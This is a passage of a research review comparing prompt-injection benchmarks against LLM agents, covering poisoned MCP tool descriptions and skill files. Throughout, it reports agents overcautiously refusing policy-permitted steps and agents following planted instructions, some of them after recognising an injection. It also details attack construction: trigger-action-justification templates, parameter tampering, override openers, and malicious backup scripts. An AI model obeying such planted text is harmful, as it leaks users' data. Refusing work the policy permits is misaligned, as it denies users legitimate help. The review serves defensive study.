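| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 7.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

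According to the paper's abstract, a larger model does not significantly improve reasoning about tool calls. This is too strong as a claim about tool use in general. The larger open model lost fewer points than the smaller one from the same family in all twelve comparisons, and the difference was 5 to 9 points for a wrong parameter name. The claim fits only the last column, where the larger models lost between 0.6 and 3 fewer points than the smaller ones.

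The abstract also says that larger models may be more vulnerable to attacks that look like normal user instructions. The evidence comes from a separate test with hostile text in tool outputs. Attacks that tried to change the agent's final answer succeeded more often against the larger model in each open family (for Qwen, 37.0% versus 28.3%), but attacks that tried to extract data or replace the task succeeded less often against the larger models.

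Xiong and colleagues explain the last column by saying that size improves a model's ability to follow a required format more than its ability to reason. Another, simpler explanation is that the agent will often get an error message when a parameter is empty or misnamed, but can get a normal-looking answer when a value is wrong. For example, an agent helping a user who is flying to France might get the weather in Paris, Texas. Most false descriptions also lead to normal-looking answers, so of the four tests, the wrong-value test most resembles the problem of a false description. It is also the test where the larger open models gained least from their size.

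## Results by model size for plausible instructions in tool descriptions

Some misleading tool descriptions contain plausible instructions for the model to follow, rather than only false information. Three papers that benchmark models on such planted instructions conclude that more capable models are easier to exploit. Each presents some evidence for this, but none shows the risk rising steadily with the number of parameters.

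### How MCPTox works

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Each test case adds one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones and pairs it with an ordinary user request. The researchers recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments, but not whether any harm followed.

GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 helped draft the poisoned descriptions from three templates. People then checked that the server's legitimate tools could carry out each unwanted action.

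| Template | When the order applies | What the model should do | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function hijacking, explicit trigger | The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do | Call a legitimate tool for an unrelated purpose | 224 |
| Function hijacking, implicit trigger | The user asks for something else, such as a new file | Call a legitimate tool for an unrelated purpose | 548 |
| Parameter tampering | The user's request needs a certain legitimate tool | Call that tool with a changed argument | 725 |

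The weather tool that requires access to the user's calendar would fit the first template. In the second, the poisoned tool is presented as something like a background check, and its description sets a rule for a class of actions. The third changes a single value, such as the recipient of an email.

The descriptions combine three parts: a trigger for when the model should act, an action for it to take, and an innocent justification, such as security. Action-only orders taken from another benchmark almost never worked. Wang and colleagues did not remove the parts one at a time, so the relative importance of the trigger and the justification is unknown.

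Parameter tampering worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, against 36.7% for the explicit trigger and 26.7% for the implicit one. The results by model average about 31% for the explicit trigger, so 36.7% may be an error, but the ranking would be the same. Wang and colleagues think tampering is hard to detect because the call still looks like the one the user wanted. It also requires the least from the model, which only has to change one argument.

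The paper's text reports 1,348 cases, but its three templates add up to 1,497, which is also the number in the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues. The paper also gives the number of risk categories as 10 in one place and 11 in another. The difference of 149 cases is about a tenth of the total, which could affect gaps of a few points between models but not the largest ones.

Each valid output counts as a success, an ignored order, a direct call to the poisoned tool, or a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases. Direct calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks. In these cases, the description misled the model, but not in the way the attacker intended.

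### Qwen3 at four sizes

The best comparison by size in MCPTox uses four Qwen3 models, each with reasoning off and on.

| Qwen3 model | Active parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% | 27.8 |
| 14B | 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% | 22.0 |
| 32B | 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 34.8 |
| 235B | 22B | 17.2% | 50.6% | 33.4 |

As model size increases, the attack success rate falls, rises and falls again in both modes. Wang and colleagues describe this as *inverse scaling*, meaning that results get worse as models get larger. The 32B model was more vulnerable than the 8B, as they point out, but the trend does not hold across all sizes.

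The 235B model is a mixture of experts, and it falls between the 14B and 32B models when ranked by active parameters. In this order, the rate rises with each model from the 14B upwards, and only the 8B model breaks the pattern. Four models are too few to show which parameter count matters, but the claim that larger models are more vulnerable fits active size better than total size.

The rates pool three versions of each description. One is the plain text, and the other two open with stock phrases that demand attention or tell the model to disregard earlier instructions. These openers raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 points, and the four Qwen3 models rank in the same order on the plain text alone. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, one opener cut the success rate of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, which suggests that a blatant opener can make a model less likely to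 follow a request.

Llama 3.1 also became more vulnerable with size, from 14.1% at 8 billion parameters to 24.6% at 70 billion, but the differences between model families are much larger. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed 70.2% of the orders, compared with at most 27.1% for the Qwen3 model of the same size. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, followed 61.8%, so small size alone does not protect a model from this attack.

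*MCP-ITP* (2026), which tests automatically generated descriptions, also reports that more capable Qwen3 models are more vulnerable, mainly because they ignore the poisoned text less often.

### The effect of reasoning mode

Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate for every Qwen3 model in MCPTox, with the weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues report an average increase of 27.8 percentage points, but that is the increase for the 8B model, and the mean across the four models is 29.5. The effect is larger than most of the differences between model sizes. For example, an 8B model with reasoning on followed more of the instructions in tool descriptions than a 235B model with reasoning off.

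Reasoning could have this effect because a model that writes out a plan may go through the requirements in its context one by one and notice an instruction it would otherwise have missed. Reasoning may also make the model better at composing the unwanted call. MCPTox records only the final call, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Other tests don't show a consistent effect of thinking. Thinking made attacks on Qwen-Flash more successful in nearly all scenarios of *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), which uses a different kind of injection. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), attacks through an agent's stored memory always succeeded against Qwen3 32B when no defence was in place, with or without thinking, so thinking could not have increased the success rate.

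A small experiment, *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), found that reasoning tended to have opposite effects in its two rounds. In the first, four of 12 attacks succeeded without reasoning but failed with it, and none did the reverse. In the second, one attack succeeded only without reasoning and two succeeded only with it. In Anthropic's browser test, reasoning made attacks on Opus 4.8 more successful and attacks on Opus 5 slightly less successful. The large effect in MCPTox may therefore be specific to Qwen3, to tool descriptions or to models of that period.

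### Checking for damage in a sandbox

A recorded tool call shows only what the model tried to do, so in *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an isolated environment with dummy sensitive files to see whether anything harmful happened. Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases in six risk categories, such as running commands, leaking data and tampering with files. They reset the environment before each case. Afterwards, scripts collected logs and file changes, and a person confirmed whether the unwanted action had taken place.

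Eight models each ran every case five times with the same client software. In half of the design, the instruction comes with a tool that is new to the agent and is presented as a requirement for using that tool. In the other half, the instruction is in the altered description of a familiar tool and is presented as routine maintenance.

| Model | Attack success | User's task completed | New tool | Familiar tool |
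|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7% | 92.5% | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 91.8% | 93.8% | 99.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 81.7% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3% | 98.0% | 56.3% | 68.8% |

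These models are all from 2025 or earlier. The agents nearly always finished the user's task as well, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model that follows instructions carefully also follows the planted ones. The two 32B models, the smallest in the test, do follow planted instructions least often. But the test provides no evidence about the smaller models that people run on laptops, and the makers of several of the other models don't publish their sizes.

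The attack succeeded against Qwen3 32B in 15% of runs in the command category, 48% in the category for bypassing permissions, and 81% to 98% in the other four. Liu and colleagues think the model sometimes "failed safely" because it couldn't follow a complex order. That is possible, but they did not check whether it could run the same commands when a user asked. The model did carry out other unwanted actions, tampering with files or reading them without permission in 96% of runs, compared with 64% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

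Instructions in familiar tools worked 95.2% of the time on average, compared with 82.8% for those in new tools. Liu and colleagues compare this to people's trust in what they know. But the wording also differed between the two groups, and instructions disguised as routine maintenance may be more convincing.

Some of the published rates are inconsistent. An overall rate should lie between the rates for the two halves, but DeepSeek V3's is below both and Qwen3 32B's is above both. The rates by category are also hard to reconcile with the stated 160 runs per model. Five of the six categories include a rate of 0.98. As a simple proportion, that requires at least 40 runs per category (one failure in 40 gives 0.975, which rounds to 0.98), or 200 runs across the five. The rates may have been weighted or adjusted in a way the paper doesn't describe, so differences of a few points in the table deserve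 little trust.

Liu and colleagues also tested a guardrail filter based on Meta's LlamaGuard with two of the models. It lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o and raised it from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini. They conclude that guardrails can be counterproductive, but the increase for Gemini is only about three runs out of 160. The weak effect on GPT-4o is better evidence of the guardrail's limits. A filter for malicious requests is unlikely to flag text that reads like a tool's operating requirements.

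Some DeepSeek and Claude agents noticed the harm they had caused and tried to undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. The paper doesn't report how often they did this. Such attempts would not help once an agent had sent private data to an outsider.

### A score for usefulness and resistance

An agent that never calls a tool will never carry out a planted order, but nobody would want to use it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in MCP Security Bench, which has 2,000 cases and 12 types of attack. They define

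net resilient performance = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 has the best score of the ten models, 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) = 0.530. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed so few tasks that its score is only 0.341 × (1 − 0.197) = 0.274.

| Model | Order in description | Request for an extra parameter | Average of 12 attacks | Tasks completed | Net score |
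|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 46.3% | 19.7% | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 58.8% | 23.4% | 37.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 98.8% | 46.6% | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 82.5% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.1% | 62.5% | 27.1% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 60.9% | 86.4% | 33.7% |
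| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 52.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 37.2% | 84.3% | 53.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a peak attack success rate of 75.83%, which doesn't appear in the table of results. The highest model average in the table is 60.94%, for DeepSeek V3.1. The introduction also mentions nine models, while the results cover ten, so the 75.83% figure may come from an earlier version.

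The net score is useful for choosing a model, but very different models can have nearly the same score. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini are about a point apart, although GPT-4o-mini completed almost twice as many tasks and more than twice as many attacks succeeded against it. Anyone comparing models by size therefore needs the rates of task completion and attack resistance as well as their product, the net score.

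Zhang and colleagues also find inverse scaling when capability is measured by the tasks a model completes. In their averages, attacks tended to succeed more often against models that completed more tasks (the correlation works out at about 0.81). The number of parameters is a poor measure of this capability. Llama 3.1's average rose by less than 4 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, while the newer Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion, was 23 points higher. Qwen3's average fell by 20 points from 8B to 30B, but the 30B model is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters.

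The results show no effect of model size within a family on how often models follow orders in tool descriptions. Llama 3.1 followed 4.9% of them at both sizes, and Qwen3 followed 1.0% at 8B and 2.1% at 30B. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 had higher rates. The tested order is not quite a plausible instruction, because it doesn't look like a requirement of the tool. It does have a pretext, as the orders in tool outputs do. The paper's overview shows the order on its own, but the full text in the appendix is written to look like a message from the user.

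The attack that adds an extra parameter is closer to a plausible instruction. The tool's definition requires the agent to supply the name of its language model, which the task doesn't need. The attack worked 76.5% of the time on average and 82.5% of the time with Qwen3 8B, which followed only 1.0% of the orders in tool descriptions. Models normally fill in required fields when they use a tool, and even a weak model can do this. A model's name is fairly harmless, so the high rates don't show that the models would have given away a password.

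Zhang and colleagues then added MCIP, a defence that uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to monitor for risky interactions. The average attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. Qwen3 8B's net score rose the most, by almost 10 points. GPT-5's net score fell by 6 points because the defence blocked many useful calls and few additional attacks.

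### Four small function-calling models

In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) tested four open models of the kind most likely to run on a private computer. The models had 3 or 8 billion parameters and were tested on 172 requests that each require one correct tool call. Unusually, each model could see every tool's code as well as its description.

All of the attacks are meant to make the model call a function that has a neutral name and one fixed argument, and whose code contains a command to delete a database table. The first attack puts the instruction in the user's query. Simple poisoning puts it at the end of every tool description. Renaming poisoning uses the descriptions to point the model to a variable in the code, which contains a second instruction.

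| Model | Correct calls, no attack | Order in query | Simple poisoning | Renaming poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 58% | 23% | 2% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 84% | 56% | 12% | 1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 94% | 95% | 74% |

The most accurate model was also the easiest to exploit, which fits the idea that skill with tools helps the attacker. But IBM's two 8B Granite models, which are one version apart, differ by 39 points on simple poisoning and by 56 points in the opposite direction on instructions in the query. Testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of 8B models.

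Qwen3 8B's 95% here is hard to compare with its 14.0% or 41.8% in MCPTox. The injected text is an open attempt to override all earlier instructions, which is cruder than a plausible requirement, and it appears in every tool description at once. The unwanted call is also much simpler than most of those in MCPTox.

Dolcetti and colleagues tested eight defences. The most successful against poisoning was to have another model write new descriptions from the code alone. This reduced the success rate of both poisoning attacks to zero and usually did little harm to accuracy. The method requires access to the code, which remote MCP servers normally don't provide.

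A second promising defence adds a code derived from a secret to the name of every approved tool, so that software can reject calls to any other tool. It caught every call to the malicious function. However, Llama 3.2 3B couldn't copy the codes exactly, so the software also rejected its correct calls. A small model may be unable to use a defence that works for larger ones. The codes would also not stop the attacks in MCPTox, which end in calls to approved tools.

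The other two defences that change what the model sees had mixed results. One hides the names of tools and variables, and the other has a program choose the tool by measuring how similar each description is to the request. The last four defences use a small guardian model to look for attacks. One of these found every poisoned tool but also flagged a very large share of unpoisoned ones. Another, which compares the chosen call with the request, flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack.

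### Models released in 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It combined 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, the software libraries that connect a model to its tools. The researchers ran the tests in late July 2026, let the tools execute, and logged any data that reached a server they controlled. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

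| Family | Smaller or lower tier | Larger or higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B: 34.3% | Mistral Large 3 (675B): 43.7% |
| Llama 4 | Scout: 28.1% | Maverick: 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 12.5% | Sonnet: 14.5% |
| Newer Claude models | Sonnet 5: 1.9% | Opus 4.8: 1.5%, Fable 5: 0.4% |

In the first three rows, the larger or higher-tier model did worse, though the Claude 4.5 gap is small. Scout and Maverick have the same number of active parameters and differ only in total parameters, so this pair doesn't fit the pattern by active size in MCPTox. The order reverses in the newest Claude models. Rates differ far more between generations than between tiers, since even Sonnet 5's rate is less than a sixth of Haiku 4.5's.

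Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, however. Attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 about twice as often as against its predecessor, Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli attribute most of the variation to how much each company invests in safety training, which they consider more important than a model's size or age. They did not measure that investment, and they acknowledge that newer models' training data may have included similar attacks.

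Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 cases and cited the poisoned description as the reason, whereas no model in MCPTox refused even 3% of the time. At least one recent model therefore recognises many of these texts, but recognition doesn't always stop the attack. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model labelled the text a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

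The rates by model cover all 45 scenarios, but only 26 of those put the instruction in a tool's description. The definition of success is also broader than in MCPTox. In about half of the successes, the model sent the data to a tool on the malicious server, which would probably have counted as a failed attack in MCPTox. A secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 12.1% of the successes.

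The framework made little difference to the overall rate, which ranged from 23.4% to 26.1% in nine of the 12 frameworks, but individual models varied more. Maverick's rate differed by as much as 36.5 points between these nine frameworks, more than twice its gap to Scout, so a test in a single framework might have ranked the two models differently.

There is also no measure of how well each model completed its tasks without an attack. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 3.6% here but 70.9% in MCPTox, and for Gemma 3 27B, whose rate was 4.1%. Neither model's rate varied across the nine frameworks. We would expect this if the models almost never managed to make a tool call in those frameworks, and their low rates would then not be evidence of resistance.

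Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions. It missed some instructions phrased as policy statements, and six of its nine false alarms were descriptions that recommended another tool.

### Do small models resist, or can they not act?

When misleading instructions rarely succeed against a small model in these tests, the model may be resisting them or may be unable to carry them out. One way to tell is to check whether it performs the same action when the instruction is given another way. Two of the studies allow this comparison, although neither was designed for it.

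| Study | Model | Order in descriptions | Same action ordered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 35.1% (tool output posing as the user) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 68.6% (tool output posing as the user) |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% (tool output posing as the user) |
| Dolcetti and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 58% (user's query) |
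| Dolcetti and colleagues | Granite 3.2 8B | 12% | 56% (user's query) |

All five models performed the action much more often when the order was in a tool's output than when it was in a description, so inability can't explain most of their low rates with descriptions. The comparison is imperfect because the orders were also worded differently, and because MCP Security Bench included the honest tools in the description attacks but not in the output attacks.

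The small models more likely overlooked the tool description, or gave it little weight, than recognised the requested action as harmful. A model that recognised the harm should also have declined when the instruction appeared in a tool's output, and Qwen3 8B usually didn't. Overlooking descriptions protects the models only from instructions placed there. Better attention to tool descriptions would make the models more useful but could remove this protection.

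Inability may still matter for longer and more complicated instructions. MCPTox and MCP-TDP have no comparison like the one above, so the low rates of Qwen3 8B in MCPTox and Qwen3 32B in MCP-TDP may or may not be due to inability. However, inability does not fully explain the MCPTox results, because Qwen3 14B followed fewer instructions than Qwen3 8B in both modes, and nothing suggests that the 14B model is worse at calling tools.

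One recent result looks more like resistance, although the attacks were in material the agent read, not in tool metadata. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test in which 62.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B had apparently succeeded. The test software had failed to deliver 38 of the intended attack texts, used one crude text in their place, and counted legitimate use of email and databases as harm. After these faults were corrected, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model had opened the planted text in 41 of them and completed 91.7% of harmless tasks, so it had usually seen the text and could generally use tools. But the attacks needed several linked steps, and success at harmless tasks doesn't prove that an 8B model could have completed those steps.

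## Plausible instructions inside skill files

A skill file consists almost entirely of instructions, so a model has to find the one step that doesn't belong among dozens or hundreds that do. It can't protect itself by refusing every instruction in the file, as it can with a hostile email.

Users are poorly placed to check skill files for malicious instructions. One skill for editing presentations is about 253,000 characters long, roughly 500 times the length that Chrome's guidance recommends for a tool description. Asking users to approve each command also protects them less than it seems to. In the October 2025 demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues, the user approved an ordinary Python command and chose not to be asked again, and the agent later ran a malicious backup script without asking. In Claude's web version, network limits blocked the script's upload. The researchers then changed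 the skill so that the model's reply included a link containing a password from the slides.

### One backup step under two policies

In February 2026, the same three researchers and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who had helped to name tool poisoning, released a benchmark called Skill-Inject. It has 23 skills for work such as editing documents, training models and handling payments. Each of its 202 test pairs combines a planted instruction with an ordinary user task. In 76 pairs, the planted instruction is one of 30 "obvious" ones that no agent should follow, such as encrypting the user's files for ransom. The other 126 pairs use 41 *context-dependent* instructions, which are legitimate or harmful depending on what the agent is authorised to do.

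One plausible instruction is a backup step in a document skill that tells the agent to copy every changed file to a central server. If the company runs that server and wants the copies, skipping the step leaves the user's work unprotected, but if a stranger runs it, following the step gives the user's files away. The wording is identical in both cases, so the agent needs information from outside the skill to tell them apart.

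Skill-Inject supplies that fact through a security policy, placed in the highest-ranking instructions each agent accepts. It tests every context-dependent pair under three conditions: no policy, a policy that permits the action, and a policy that forbids it. Carrying out the action is correct when the policy permits it. With no policy, the researchers count carrying it out as a successful attack but acknowledge that the right answer is unclear.

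The forbidding policies could be more explicit. The policy for the backup step bans file transfers to *unapproved* destinations without naming any, and the skill describes its destination as the company's own server. An agent could therefore classify the upload as compliant and go ahead with it.

### Results for context-dependent instructions

Each model ran in its maker's coding agent (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google). A separate language model examined the agent's reply, files and command history to decide whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the planted instruction. In the table, the gap is the permitted rate minus the forbidden rate. A model that always obeyed the policy would have a gap of 100 points.

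| Model | No policy | Permitted | Forbidden | Gap (points) | User's task completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.8 | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 27.3 | 77.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 9.3 | 64.8% |
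| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | 17.3 | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 | 89.6% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and don't match its main text, which describes a chart of what seems to be the same test and gives 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 with no policy, 52% for Sonnet 4.5 and 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The appendix figures are probably more accurate. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, later measured 36.0% for Sonnet 4.5 in the same agent, which is close to the appendix figure and well below the chart's 52%. The appendix rates also fit a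 total of 139 pairs rather than 126. Fujinuma and colleagues took 139 pairs from the benchmark, so its creators may have enlarged the set without updating the main text.

Forbidding the action lowered the rate for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, but often not by much. Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the forbidden actions.

### Caution and failure to follow the skill

Haiku 4.5 has the lowest attack success rates in the table, apart from Opus under a permitting policy. But it completed the fewest user tasks, and it carried out only 12.2% of the additional steps that the policy expressly permitted. Because it left out most additional steps even when they were permitted, its low attack success rates don't show that it can tell wanted steps from unwanted ones. GPT-4, which is much older, had the lowest attack success rate of all and the lowest task completion. The researchers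 attribute this mainly to its short context, since many of the skill files were too long for it to process.

Opus 4.5 has a different problem, which is that permission made it *less* willing to carry out the additional step. It could clearly follow skills, since it completed 96.1% of the tasks. In one case it set up a code repository as the user had asked but skipped the setup script, and told the user that both the script and the policy permitting it were part of an attack. The researchers suggest that the model took a policy vouching for a suspicious step as part of the same attack. They also say that they did not try hard to make the policy sound innocent, and their example ends with a blunt demand for compliance, so a real company's policy might work better.

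The gap column partly corrects for this. GPT-5.2 followed only 6.5% of the forbidden instructions, but it also followed only 21.6% of the permitted ones, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks alone. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had the largest gap. It carried out many forbidden actions but responded to the policy more than any other model. Even so, its gap was less than a third of what perfect obedience would produce.

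Resistance is also hard to distinguish from failure in other tests of skills. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark of 879 attacks, attributes many of the attacks' apparent failures to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file. *SkillGuard* (2026), a study of permission checks, links some failed attacks on Claude Code to the agent's lower success at ordinary skill tasks. Agents that leave skills unread avoid the attacks but lose the benefits of legitimate skills, whether the model is small or large. In tests published by Vals AI, legitimate skills raised accuracy by 19.0 points for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 and by slightly less for Grok 4.6.

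### The claim that scaling will not help

Skill-Inject concludes that scaling up models will not solve the problem. Schmotz and colleagues had made the same claim in October, but they had demonstrated their attacks only on Claude and had not compared model sizes.

The new results allow comparisons within four series of models, and neither smaller nor larger models did consistently better. With no policy, the smaller Gemini 3 model followed planted instructions 22 points more often than the larger one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed them 7 points less often than Max, the two Gemini 2.5 models were less than a point apart, and the middle-tier Claude model did worst in its series. Judged by the gap between permitted and forbidden actions, the smaller model did better in the GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 pairs, and the larger one did better in the Gemini 2.5 pair.

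This supports the more careful statement in the body of the paper, that robustness does not rise steadily with size or general ability. It can't support a forecast, because none of the companies publishes its models' sizes, the tiers may differ in training as well as size, and all the models date from before February 2026. Training for a particular job seems to matter a good deal, as GPT-5.2-Codex followed about twice as many instructions as GPT-5.2. Both Gemini 3 models also followed more than their predecessors.

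One argument supports Skill-Inject's conclusion about scaling better than the paper's data do. If a proper backup and a theft differ only in who owns the server, a more capable model reading the same text can't tell them apart any better. But a capable model could notice that it doesn't know who owns the server and ask the user before uploading anything. Scaling might well make models more likely to ask, and Skill-Inject does not report how often agents did.

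*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) tested 12 kinds of harmful behaviour on five models covering a wider range of sizes. The average attack success rate was 18.7% for Qwen3 8B, 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 41.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following complex setup instructions. But Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and Sonnet, a much more capable commercial one, had the two lowest averages, so ability alone can't explain the ranking. Sonnet's results also varied sharply by type of behaviour. It never downloaded a remote program or sent data out, but it followed 82.0% of the instructions that made its responses slower, the highest rate of any model. *SkillJect* (2026), which tunes its attacks automatically, likewise found Sonnet 4.6 more resistant than the other models it tested in Claude Code, but not immune.

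### Very harmful instructions

Agents shouldn't need a policy for the obvious instructions. The next table shows the share of these instructions that each agent carried out in a single run, then the share that succeeded at least once in five runs. One version of the five-run test varied the skill, the user's task and the instruction's position in the skill file, while the other varied only the position.

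| Model | Single run | Five runs, everything varied | Five positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 75.3% | 94.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 80.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 91.7% | 61.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 72.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 97.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 83.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 94.4% | 63.9% |

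Some models appear to do better over five runs than in one, which would be impossible with the same cases and scoring. The researchers explain that the two five-run tests used different instructions and different judging models, so only comparisons within a column are safe. This also makes the table weak evidence for their view that the position of the line matters most. The single-run column also covers 82 cases, not the 76 in the paper's description of the benchmark.

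Model size predicts the rates within each column no better than before. Haiku has the lowest rate of the Claude models in all three columns, while Gemini 3 Flash has a higher rate than Pro in two columns and a lower one when everything varied. Haiku's 35.8% is four times its rate for context-dependent instructions, so its low rate for those instructions doesn't reflect a general refusal to do harm.

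Agents were more easily misled when the harmful part was in a separate script and the skill file only told them to run it. Attacks using context-dependent instructions succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with plain text. For obvious instructions, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text gives an average increase of over 30 points, which doesn't match its own figures. Agents often ran the script without opening it. Published malicious skills have a similar structure. *AgentCanary* (2026) contains 110 tests based on real malicious skills, all with the unsafe logic in an executable component.

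The researchers also added one sentence to the skill's short description, which the agent reads at startup. This raised the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy and from 26.1% to 43.7% when a policy forbade the action. They think the sentence makes the harmful step look like part of the skill's normal behaviour before the agent starts work. Repetition could also explain the increase, because the model now reads the instruction in two places. In their October demonstration, Schmotz and colleagues had found that it made no difference whether the instruction was in the description or the body.

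### Asking a model to inspect the skill first

The same models are much better at spotting planted instructions when their only task is to inspect the skill. Skill-Inject tested this by asking seven models whether to use a given skill, yes or no. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 4.4% of the poisoned ones, but when working as an agent, it had carried out 26.6% of the context-dependent instructions.

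In both series, the higher-tier model recommended fewer poisoned skills. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 35.3% of them and Max 16.2%, while Sonnet 4.5 recommended 10.3%, more than twice Opus's share. When a company policy permitted the additional step, making the skill acceptable, Mini recommended 67.6% and Max 42.6%. Opus and Sonnet, which had recommended few of the poisoned skills, recommended none of the permitted ones either.

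### Guardian models

A *guardian* is a second model placed between the agent and its skills. Fujinuma and colleagues, at Patronus AI and NVIDIA, tested two versions in June 2026. The static guardian rewrites every skill before the agent starts. The dynamic guardian withholds the skill and answers the agent's questions about it while the agent works. For Sonnet 4.5, they compared both guardians with two simpler defences: a general list of 48 security rules and a warning about the specific attack.

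| Agent | Protection | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 48 general rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Targeted warning | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Dynamic guardian, Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Dynamic guardian, Haiku 4.5 | 19.4% | 85.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Static guardian, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2% | 87.0% |
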